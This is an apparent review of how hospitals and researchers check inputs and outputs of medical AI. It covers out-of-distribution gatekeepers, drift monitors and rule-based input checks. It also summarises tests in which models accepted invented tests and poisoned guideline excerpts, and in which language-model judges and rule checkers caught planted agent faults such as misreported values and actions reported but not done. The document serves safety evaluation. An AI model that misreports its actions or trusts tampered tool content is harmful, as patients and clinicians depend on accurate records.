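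These figures come from a test with only about 50 normal pelvic scans, so a single scan changes the false-alarm rate by two percentage points. Of the 36 real anomalies, 22 came from scans with different acquisition settings, and the gatekeeper may have responded partly to the settings. It also missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors place between the prostate and the rectum. Missing five of 36 would limit sensitivity to 86%, so the 91% figure must either exclude these patients or come from a different threshold.

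Kadhim and colleagues found no threshold that suits every hospital, and they recommend calibration for each site, scanner and task. They did not test whether scans with high scores led to worse synthetic CTs. A hospital could therefore use the gatekeeper to select scans for review, but it could not yet assume an unflagged scan is safe to process.

### Control charts for a stream of images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from the FDA, combines OOD detection with statistical process control, a method from manufacturing. The method separates the ordinary variation of a process from changes that have a particular cause. One reason to apply it to images is that hospitals sometimes mislabel scans, so a scan's header may not match what the image shows.

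The researchers first trained a network to produce features for each image. This network is separate from the task model, so theirs is a system-level check, although it measures distance much as the detectors inside a task model do. They then compared the features **A** of a new image with the average features **B** of the training images by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{B}}{\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{B}\rVert}$$

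The score is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A control chart plots the scores in order of arrival, with limits at *μ* ± 3*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for familiar images. Any image whose score falls outside the limits triggers an alarm.

With adult chest X-rays as the expected input, this chart flagged 98.4% of other images, such as bone X-rays and CT scans, and 0.9% of the adult chest X-rays themselves. Children's chest X-rays were harder to separate from adult ones. The chart flagged 85.4% of them, but also 14.9% of the adult images. If four of a day's 100 chest X-rays came from children, it would catch three or four of them and raise about 14 false alarms.

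The results depended heavily on the choice of features. Simple measures of brightness and texture could not separate chest X-rays from other images. In a test with CT slices, a network trained without labels caught only 1.4% of the slices that showed the body from the wrong direction, while networks trained with labels caught about 98%. But those labels marked which slices were wrong, so the networks had been trained on the same fault they were tested on.

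To detect drift, Zamzmi and colleagues averaged the scores for each day and used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time. For a fall in similarity, the calculation can take this form:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+\mu_0-x_i-k)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the average on day *i*, *μ*₀ is its normal value, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, often *σ*/2. The check raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*, often 4*σ*.

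Suppose familiar images score 0.90 on average, and the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.01. Unfamiliar images that score 0.40 then replace 4 in every 100, which lowers the daily average to 0.88. The three-sigma limit is 0.87, so the ordinary chart never raises an alarm. The cumulative sum uses a *k* of 0.005, so each day adds 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.005 = 0.015. On the third day the total reaches 0.045, which exceeds the limit of 0.04.

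The researchers simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT test, 0–1% of each day's slices were wrongly oriented during the first month and 3–5% during the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, while the ordinary chart first did so on day 34. In the chest X-ray test, the share of other images rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, and CUSUM detected the change on day 31, the day it began. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, an earlier preprint (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), attributes the two-day result to chest X-rays in its abstract but to CT slices in its results section.

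A two-day delay is short for a problem that might otherwise last for months, but about eight wrongly oriented slices would have arrived by then, and only a check on single images could have stopped them. The simulated change was also sudden, whereas real drift may be gradual or seasonal. When the researchers added children's X-rays to the adult stream, CUSUM detected the change quickly but had raised false alarms before it. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be younger patients, a new scanner or a different hospital site.

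### Which images to compare with

A hospital that buys an AI product usually can't inspect the product's internal features or training images. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for this situation in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They installed it at two UK National Health Service trusts and ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial products. The monitor used a separate image network to extract features from each X-ray, reduced them to 27 components and scored the X-ray with Hotelling's *T*², the statistic the Japanese PET-CT study used for dose records.

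At one site, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. That share mostly reflects the threshold, which the researchers had set so that a little under 10% of the images would exceed it. They judged that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient. They did not report how many of the other 820 had such problems, so the monitor's sensitivity is unknown.

FAMOS also monitors the products' answers, which can reveal a change in the inputs that doesn't show up in the image scores. For each finding, it estimates the probability of a positive answer given the patient's age and sex, then accumulates evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. If the expected probability is 10%, doubling the odds raises it to 18%. A positive answer then adds ln(0.182/0.10) = 0.60 to the sum and a negative one subtracts about 0.10, so a run of unexpected positives soon triggers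 an alarm.

Most findings were stable, with three drift signals for one product and one for the other. Luis and colleagues tested many findings, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the signals may be due to chance. The test did not use the correct diagnoses, so a signal could not show that a product had become less accurate.

The study also showed that a log can expire before anyone examines it. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the other site's data after that, so they could not analyse that site's inputs or the products' answers. A hospital investigating an injury two months after it happened would have had the same problem.

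FAMOS compares each X-ray with other X-rays from the same hospital. If most patients there differ from those in a product's training data, FAMOS will treat their X-rays as typical while the product performs badly on them. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, has proposed comparing each patient's image with the product's own data instead. Coleman (2026) calls this method Digital Similarity Analysis in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and argues that a demographic summary of the training data isn't enough, because two patients of the same age, sex and race can have very different images.

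The proposed score has four parts: the image's similarity to the training data as a whole, the share of training images that closely resemble it, its similarity to the data used to test the product, and its similarity to the closest test image. The test data would count for more because the product's accuracy was measured on them. The manufacturer or an outside company would run the comparison without releasing the data. If the image was an outlier, the physician could choose not to use the product, ask for additional confirmation, or give the product's answer less weight.

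Nobody has yet established thresholds for such a system, and Coleman says that they need empirical testing. The comparison would use general visual features, so manufacturers would not have to reveal how their products process an image. The FDA team's difficulty with simple brightness and texture measures suggests that success will depend on which features are chosen. Coleman also acknowledges that products will not necessarily fail on outliers, so a trial would have to measure how often they err on flagged and unflagged images.

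This kind of check also depends more on the model than a weight rule does, because the reference set has to change each time the manufacturer trains the product on new data.

### An insulin program with separate parts for conversation and dosing

Text and speech need a different arrangement, since a patient can describe a blood sugar reading in many ways. On 23 December 2025, FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin program for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (FDA, 2025) describes a phone app for patients, a web portal for clinicians and a cloud application with two parts, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. Patients can type or speak to report their readings, meals, symptoms and doses.

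The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The program computes its instructions from these settings. UpDoc's own summary, which accompanies FDA's clearance letter, lists further limits. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%. Repeated dose decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the program locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

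The decision summary also covers changes that UpDoc may make later without a new application, such as taking readings from another app or glucose monitor. Every such change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. Imported values must match manually entered ones exactly, and the rate of incorrect unit conversions must be zero. Some glucose meters report in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, and the numbers differ by a factor of about 18, so a reading of 7 mmol/L must become 126 mg/dL. Engineers can realistically achieve zero conversion errors because the conversion is a single multiplication that they can test across the whole range of readings.

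Neither the decision summary nor the summary attached to the letter mentions a language model. The claim that the software uses one comes from its maker, UpDoc (2026), which announced in June that it had received clearance for the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The law firm McGuireWoods also attributes this description to the company. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, says the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the company's patent describes the same division, although a patent doesn't prove how the finished product works. FDA's documents show only that the agency cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to.

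The design limits the harm from a misheard number but can't ensure that the number is right. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL. A patient says "one fifteen", and the program records 150. Both readings are common in people with diabetes, so a range check would accept either. A reading of 115 calls for no change in dose, but the recorded 150 could contribute to an increase, which would be wrong even though the program calculated it correctly. The 20% limit and the clinician's maximum would limit the increase, whereas a language model that chose doses freely might not.

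The decision summary says that the company's software tests and user studies were adequate, but it doesn't give a figure for how often the Conversation Service records a wrong value. UpDoc's summary says the company did no clinical testing. The evidence is therefore mainly about the product's design and doesn't show how many bad inputs the finished system stops.

### A language model that only fills in the form

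An experimental system for diagnosing appendicitis in children divides the work similarly, and *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) reports measurements of it. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a note and extracts values such as temperature and white-cell count. Fixed rules check the values, and a separate statistical model, trained on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, estimates the risk.

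The rules accept an age of 0 to 18 years, a temperature of 35 to 42 °C and a white-cell count of 3 to 50 billion per litre. They mark any value outside these limits as missing instead of moving it to the nearest limit. Suppose a note gives a temperature of 98.6 without a unit, and the language model passes it on. A rule that moved it to the nearest limit would record the child's temperature as 42 °C, a dangerous fever. The system instead treats the temperature as unknown, and the risk model can work without it.

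The table compares the whole system with language models that diagnosed directly from the same notes. It covers other children from Regensburg and a second group from Düsseldorf.

| System | Regensburg: missed appendicitis (of 86) | Regensburg: false diagnoses (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed appendicitis (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false diagnoses (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
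| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

The combined system missed far fewer cases than its language model did alone. But in Düsseldorf, it diagnosed appendicitis in 43 of the 71 children who didn't have it, a specificity of 39.4%. Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each note, which changed the order of the facts but not their content. On the Regensburg notes, the swap lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% for the combined system and from 75% to 62% for GPT-5.5. On the Düsseldorf notes, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy to 80%, above the combined system's 76%, although GPT-5.5 still missed more cases.

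These results favour the combined system as a whole, but they don't show how much the input checks contributed. The system's risk model was trained on data from 580 children with known diagnoses, many of them similar to those in the Regensburg test, and the language models had no such training. The comparison also didn't test the system without the rules. Developers have since released newer language models, which might do better at either job.

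The notes were also artificial. The researchers filled a template from hospital tables and had Llama rewrite it, so the notes had few of the abbreviations and copied passages that make real records difficult. Even so, an audit of 31 rewritten notes found errors in 3.4% of the facts checked. In one note, a missing value had become zero. Another note gives a count of "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", which is too low by a factor of 1,000. The rule would accept 7.7 because it checks only the number, not the unit. If a note correctly gave 7,700 per microlitre and the language model copied that number, the rule would discard it.

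Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that their checks are better at catching implausible values than plausible wrong ones. They also consider it an advantage that the system gave every child a risk score. This could be a weakness when a note is nearly empty, because the risk model can return a score even with most values missing. Their design lets the rules send the clinician a question instead. UpDoc's lock is more cautious because it withholds a dose increase until someone has looked into the new symptom.

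### Unforeseen faults and fallible gatekeepers

People can only write rules against faults they have thought of, so critics of this design can fairly say that no list will ever be complete. A hospital might write a rule for hip implants and forget about spinal rods. Listing what the system may accept, instead of what it must reject, partly solves this problem. UpDoc's lock stops the program at any symptom outside the plan, so nobody had to foresee every symptom. However, even a patient with a harmless new symptom may have to seek medical attention before getting another dose instruction.

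Such a list works for symptoms, units and file types, but nobody can list every acceptable MRI. Here a gatekeeper trained on normal images replaces the list, and it is itself a model that makes mistakes, such as missing the five spacers. Because the researchers trained it on normal scans, they didn't have to list faults, but the gatekeeper still had to learn how much normal scans vary. Kadhim and colleagues suggest that it may have mistaken the gel for ordinary variation in that part of the body.

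Supporters can reply that a gatekeeper doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it fails on different inputs from the task model. This is plausible when the two use different evidence, such as a scan and a surgical record, but less certain when both are neural networks that process the same image. The FDA team's chest X-ray network learned its features by separating healthy images from abnormal ones, which is close to what many diagnostic models do, so it could ignore the same details as those models. FAMOS uses features from RAD-DINO, a Microsoft network that learned from chest X-rays without diagnostic labels. That may reduce the overlap with the products it monitors, but Luis and colleagues did not test this.

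Checks also need maintenance. A limit on doses becomes wrong when doctors adopt a more concentrated insulin, and a gatekeeper calibrated on one scanner may reject every scan from its replacement. Fixed rules are easier to update, because an engineer can read the outdated limit and change it, whereas someone has to investigate why a gatekeeper has started to reject good scans.

None of these studies of gatekeepers and monitors measured how often the check and the task model failed on the same input. Without that figure, a hospital can't tell whether adding a gatekeeper would reduce undetected failures from 20% to 4%, as in the earlier example, or leave them at 20%. Researchers could measure this by running the check and the task model on the same bad inputs and counting how many both miss.

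## Which errors models notice and which errors fixed rules catch

To learn which bad inputs a model misses and a separate check catches, researchers need inputs with known faults. Clinical notes work well because someone can alter one sentence and leave the rest of the note sound. In August 2026, Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 language models on 680 pairs of notes from four collections, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The notes in each pair differ by one sentence, which contains an error in one note and is correct in the other. In one pair, the erroneous note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the correct note gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. The models had to say whether each note contained an error without seeing the other note in the pair, and 13 of the 15 did worse than chance.

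### Why a model that flags everything can score well

Researchers usually score this task with F1, which combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision (the share of its flags that are right):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If half of the notes in a test contain errors, a model that flags every note has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A model that catches 60% of the errors and flags 30% of the correct notes has an F1 of only 0.63, even though it can clearly tell some of the incorrect notes from the correct ones. Plain accuracy ranks the two models properly, at 50% and 65%, but it also rewards flagging everything when errors are common. In the Japanese collection, 190 of the 295 notes contain errors, so flagging every note gives an accuracy of 64%.

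Zhang and Beheshti counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the note with the error and did not flag the matching note without it. A model that flags every note therefore scores zero, and tossing a coin for each note scores 25%. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the four collections and over four combinations of prompt and sampling method.

| Model | Erroneous notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Pairs with both right |
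|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 44.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 48.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 79.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 4.6% |

On the largest collection, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest paired scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%, so a hospital that chose a model by F1 would have picked one of the worst by paired score.

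Random guessing would score 25%, because it gives the two notes in a pair different verdicts half the time and gets half of those pairs right. A model that overlooks the altered sentence gives both notes the same verdict and scores zero, so a score below 25% doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing at detecting errors. A fairer measure is the share of erroneous notes flagged minus the share of correct notes flagged, since guessing at random and flagging every note both score zero. By this measure, Qwen 3-32B scores about 21 points out of a possible 100, and Gemma 3-4B scores about 1. The best of these models therefore had some ability to tell the notes apart, but too little for a hospital to rely on.

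The models also had to quote evidence for each verdict. Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs from the largest collection in which a model had flagged both notes as wrong. In about 70% of these pairs, the evidence quoted from the erroneous note overlapped with the altered sentence, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38%, the model quoted the matching sentence from both notes. The models often found the sentence that mattered but could not judge whether it was true. They may have quoted it partly because the altered sentence often names a diagnosis or a microbe, which makes it an obvious choice.

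Changing the prompt mostly changed how often the models flagged notes. When the researchers told them to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, seven of the 15 switched from flagging most notes to passing most notes on at least one collection. Under either prompt, at least 13 models stayed below 25%. The language of the notes also mattered. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, so a hospital that tuned such a model on notes in one language could not assume the same false-alarm rate in another.

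The study tested 15 models with downloadable weights and up to 70 billion parameters, which a hospital could run on its own computers, plus GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. It did not include the strongest current models. On the largest collection, GPT-5 mini got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, against 24.3% for the best of the other 15, so newer and larger models may well do much better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 medical benchmarks, including the one that supplied this collection. Its main ranking uses the average win rate over many benchmarks, which can't show whether a model told the two notes in a pair apart.

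### Invented tests, false claims and altered guidelines

A model might notice something that doesn't exist more easily than a plausible wrong diagnosis, which takes medical skill to judge. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Model Assurance Analysis*, wrote 300 case descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

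On average, the models failed in 66% of cases, and a warning in the prompt reduced this to 44%. The warning was a single line reminding the model that the input could contain inaccuracies. It lowered the failure rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23% (Medical Economics, 2025). Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invention in 65% of runs without a warning and in 7.67% with one. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o by default but improved much more with the warning. It could evidently recognise most of the inventions, but without the warning it usually answered as though they were real.

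All 300 of the original cases contained something invented, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. A model that doubted every test name would have scored perfectly. The results also don't show how often the warning would make a model question a real but rare test. Running matched cases with a rare test in place of the invented one would measure that.

A fixed rule could catch some of these inventions without any warning. If the hospital's laboratory keeps a catalogue of the tests it can run, a rule that looks up each test name there would reject "serum neurostatin" every time. It would also reject a real test whose name was misspelled. It would do little against the "cardiac spiral sign", because doctors describe physical signs in free text and no catalogue lists all the phrases they might use.

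False claims about real treatments are harder for a rule to catch, because every word in them may be genuine. In 2026, Omar and others published a test of 20 models in *The Lancet Digital Health*, using more than a million prompts. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted false information in about 32% of cases, and in almost 47% when it appeared in a realistic hospital discharge summary. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The higher rate for discharge summaries matters because most inputs to a hospital's software look like them, and a model that rejects an odd claim from an internet forum may accept the same claim in a hospital record.

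Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more direct in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*. They gave 21 models 500 cases, each with an authentic excerpt from a clinical guideline and a copy containing one harmful change, and had the models choose between them. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of the 10,500 trials, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse than guessing on removed warnings, deleted allergy information, ignored contraindications and wrong doses, choosing the altered version in 54% to 62% of trials.

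Ordinary software can detect all of these changes by comparing the excerpt character by character with a stored copy of the guideline. It doesn't need to understand the text, and it finds a deleted warning as easily as an added word. The hospital needs a copy it trusts, however, and the comparison won't reveal errors in the original.

### Missing information, excessive doses and wrong units

A test that mixes sound questions with faulty ones can show the drawbacks of a warning. For *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Of these, 74 describe a dose that the product labels permit and 114 describe one that they prohibit. The other 42 can't be answered as written, usually because they leave out a necessary fact. For instance, one person asks about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol but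 doesn't say when they took the first.

The researchers tested eight models under several conditions. One prompt contained only the question and the answer format. Another added a checklist that told the model to look at strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. A third supplied a sheet of correct dosing facts. The table shows results for four of the models. "Recognised" is the share of the 42 unanswerable questions that the model identified as unanswerable, and "accuracy" is measured over all 230 questions.

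| Model | Recognised: question only | Recognised: checklist | Recognised: dosing facts | Accuracy: question only | Accuracy: checklist | Accuracy: dosing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% | 33.3% | 2.4% | 54.3% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.7% | 59.5% | 28.6% | 57.8% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.0% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% | 30.9% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 78.6% | 95.2% | 66.7% | 54.8% | 42.6% | 67.0% |

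The two newest models were much better at recognising missing information, and the checklist helped all eight models do so. But with the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini answered only 31 of the 188 answerable questions correctly, and its overall accuracy fell below that of a program that always answers yes. The checklist made it more likely to treat any question as incomplete, including those that contained all the necessary facts. On a test made up entirely of faulty inputs, this change would have looked like a large improvement.

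The dosing facts raised the accuracy of all eight models but made six of them worse at recognising missing information. Perhaps models tend to apply a rule given in the prompt even when the question lacks the information required to apply it. If so, developers who add reference documents to a prompt should retest how the model handles incomplete inputs.

Asking a model the same question again exposes few of these mistakes. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of repeated runs, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions.

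The models also approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini accepted 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total matched the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose was 1,000 mg. A rule would check the dose against both limits. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program of such rules, which searched each question for a drug, a dose and a time. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and answered 13 of those correctly, hardly better than guessing among three answers. The limits are simple to encode, so the difficulty was probably in reading questions written in people's own words.

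This supports designs in which a language model turns the text into fields and rules then check them. If the time of the last dose is a required field, leaving it empty stops the calculation. The weak point is then the step that fills in the fields. In the appendicitis system, for example, a missing value in one note had become zero before the rules ran.

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines the mistakes that models make when they calculate medical scores from ordinary notes. These are the models' own errors on sound inputs, and the models are now old, but the study shows why it matters where a rule is applied. In one type of error, a model treats a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL. The correct value is about 1.5 mg/dL, so the number used in the formula is nearly 90 times too high. A range check on the original note would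 find nothing wrong, but one applied after the model reads the note and before the calculation would stop the error. In another type, a model continues with a calculation although a required value is missing. A separate calculator can prevent this by requiring that value before it runs, unless the language model makes one up.

When Wang and colleagues required every step to be right as well as the final answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of its correct answers therefore relied on a wrong formula or a misread value, and an output check of the final answer alone would have passed them.

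### Faults planted in an agent's work

In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri compared language models with fixed rules on the same faults. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software, looked up laboratory results and placed orders in a simulated health record. The faults were in the agents' actions and reports, so the experiment bears on bad inputs only by analogy. Skipping a laboratory check, for instance, is a different fault from receiving a record with no laboratory result. The comparison is still useful because both kinds of checker had to decide whether something in a clinical record was wrong.

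Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted fault. Six language models, all with downloadable weights, judged the correct and the faulty runs separately. A rule-based checker with access to the full record examined the same runs. It checked, among other things, whether the agent had the right patient, had looked up the required laboratory result and had ordered the right dose. The table gives the share of faults each method caught. A majority means that most of the six judges flagged the run.

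| Planted fault | Cases | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100% | 90% |
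| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The checker and the majority together caught 97%.

The checker's results depended on which rules its author had written. When a rule covered a fault, the checker usually caught every case. It missed all 60 wrong clinical codes, and its description mentions no rule for them. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the same researcher designed both the rules and the faults. The experiment also can't show how often the checker would flag correct work, because a run counted as correct only if it passed the checker. The judges flagged about 6% of the correct runs.

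The judges caught wrong units, which the checker mostly missed. Only the unit had changed, for example from milliequivalents to milligrams, so a rule that compared only the numbers would miss the error. This is encouraging for cases like the patient whose weight in pounds was recorded as kilograms, but the judges had the advantage of seeing the task and the health record data, which they could check the unit against.

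The judges had the most trouble detecting misreported values, where the agent's reasoning or answer gave a figure that contradicted the record. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had passed runs with this fault, and in nine of them the judge had mentioned the contradiction. Similarly, a model recognised the blank ECG and still chose a diagnosis. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered their ability to detect misreported values by 18 points. A plausible explanation from the agent may have persuaded them.

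### Comparing facts and judging them

Access to the record made more difference than the wording of the instructions. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Many faults left the final answer unchanged, so these judges had no evidence of them. Adding the health record data to the list of the agent's actions improved detection of misreported values by 64 points.

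This experiment and the study of paired notes had four models in common, so their results can be roughly compared. The table shows the share of faulty items flagged minus the share of correct items flagged, in percentage points. The figures for agent runs come from judges that were given the whole run, including the data from the record.

| Model | Clinical notes | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 6 | 67 |
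| Qwen 3-32B | 21 | 81 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 6 | 81 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17 | 73 |

The prompts and settings differed, but the gap is very large. The most likely reason is that the two tasks require different abilities. Most of the faults in the agent runs contradicted something else the judge could see, such as an instruction or a laboratory result. In the clinical notes, the model had to know enough medicine to decide whether a diagnosis fitted the symptoms. Models of this size seem fairly good at comparing facts but poor at judging a single fact from their own knowledge.

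MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3-27B with additional medical training, did better than the general model on the notes but worse on the agent runs, where it failed to flag four of the nine doses that were ten times too high. The other five judges flagged all nine.

A working hospital system will often have less to compare than Ghafouri's judges had. *MedFabric* (2026) criticizes tests for false medical statements in general because many of them give the detector the exact passage that shows whether a statement is true. In practice the software has to find that passage first, and it often finds the wrong one, so the published results exaggerate how well the detectors would work. Omissions are another difficulty. Ghafouri cites a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues in which language models detected additions and changes in AI-written clinical notes but did little better than chance at noticing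 what the notes left out.

### How much a second check adds

Ghafouri's figures let us calculate how many faults the checker and the judges should catch together, which the studies of gatekeepers and monitors left open. The checker missed 29% of the faults, and the judges' majority vote missed 13%. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss 3.8% of the faults (0.29 × 0.13), and together they would catch 96%. They actually caught 97%.

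If the misses are related, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. It is zero when they are unrelated and positive when the two checks tend to miss the same inputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss rises to 0.038 + 0.5 × 0.153 = 0.114, and the two together catch only 89%. The judges alone caught 87%, so the hospital would be maintaining a whole set of rules for two additional points. The correlation can't go much higher than 0.6 with these miss rates. At that level the checker misses everything that the judges miss, and it adds nothing.

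The table of faults suggests that the combined detection rate reached 97% because the checker and the judges mostly missed different types of fault, although the figure alone looks like the result of unrelated misses. The judges caught all the wrong units and wrong codes, which the checker missed, while the checker caught all the skipped checks, contradictory orders and unfinished actions, some of which the judges missed. Only misreported values could escape both, so the roughly 12 of 416 faults that did must all have been of that type. The combined detection rate for misreported values was only about 80%.

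The 97% detection rate therefore depends on the mix of faults in the experiment. With the same checker and judges, the rate would be closer to 80% at a hospital where most errors were misreported values, and it would have been 100% in this test without those errors. A single detection rate for a pair of checks is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know which faults it is likely to see.

Two checks' misses can be correlated even when neither check influences the other, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose 80% of bad inputs are easy and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each check misses 80% of those. Suppose also that the checks fail independently within each group. Each check then misses 20% of bad inputs overall. If their misses were independent overall, 4% of bad inputs would get past both. The actual share is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%,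 more than three times as much, and nearly all of it consists of hard inputs. The correlation between the misses is 0.56.

Language models can also fail together because developers train them on much of the same text, so a false statement in that text can mislead all of them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers published information about an invented disease, bixonimania, and chatbots then described it as real. A second chatbot that had learned from the same pages, or found them in a search, would have confirmed the first one's answer.

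Such overlap limited the benefit of combining the six judges. On average, each caught 84% of the faults. If they had failed independently, a majority of at least four would have caught about 94%, but the actual majority caught only 87%. Combining all six also increased the gap between the percentages of faulty and correct runs flagged only from 81 points, for the best single judge, to about 85. The rule-based checker was weaker than the combined judges, but adding it raised detection from 87% to 97% because it missed different faults. The hospital would also have to deal with false alarms from both the judges and the checker.

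Any kind of check can fail if a fact is missing. In the alteplase case, no check had the patient's true weight, so making one of them more accurate, or adding another that used the recorded weight, would not have helped.

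## What happened when clinical systems met unsuitable inputs

Unlike researchers who plant faults in test data, clinics don't know how many of their inputs are bad, or which ones. Even a check that works as intended can cause trouble for patients whose inputs it rejects. One of the best-documented examples comes from Thailand, where Google tested software that reads photographs of the eye.

### A quality check in Thai eye clinics

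Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. In April 2020, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that began using Google's software to detect the condition.

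Under the old procedure, a nurse photographed the retina and sent every photograph to a specialist, who usually worked elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but not to grade the damage. Nurses often collected normal-looking photographs for several weeks before emailing them, and the specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days.

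Google's software could in principle assess a retinal photograph in under ten minutes, but only if the image was good enough. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and, to protect its accuracy, made it reject images below a set standard. In the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of them. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Some clinics left the ceiling lights on, according to *From Proof of Concept to Production*, and bright light narrows the pupil, so the camera captures less of the retina. One nurse who couldn't get a single clean picture took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair. A specialist might have been able to make one, but software that checks each photograph separately can reject both.

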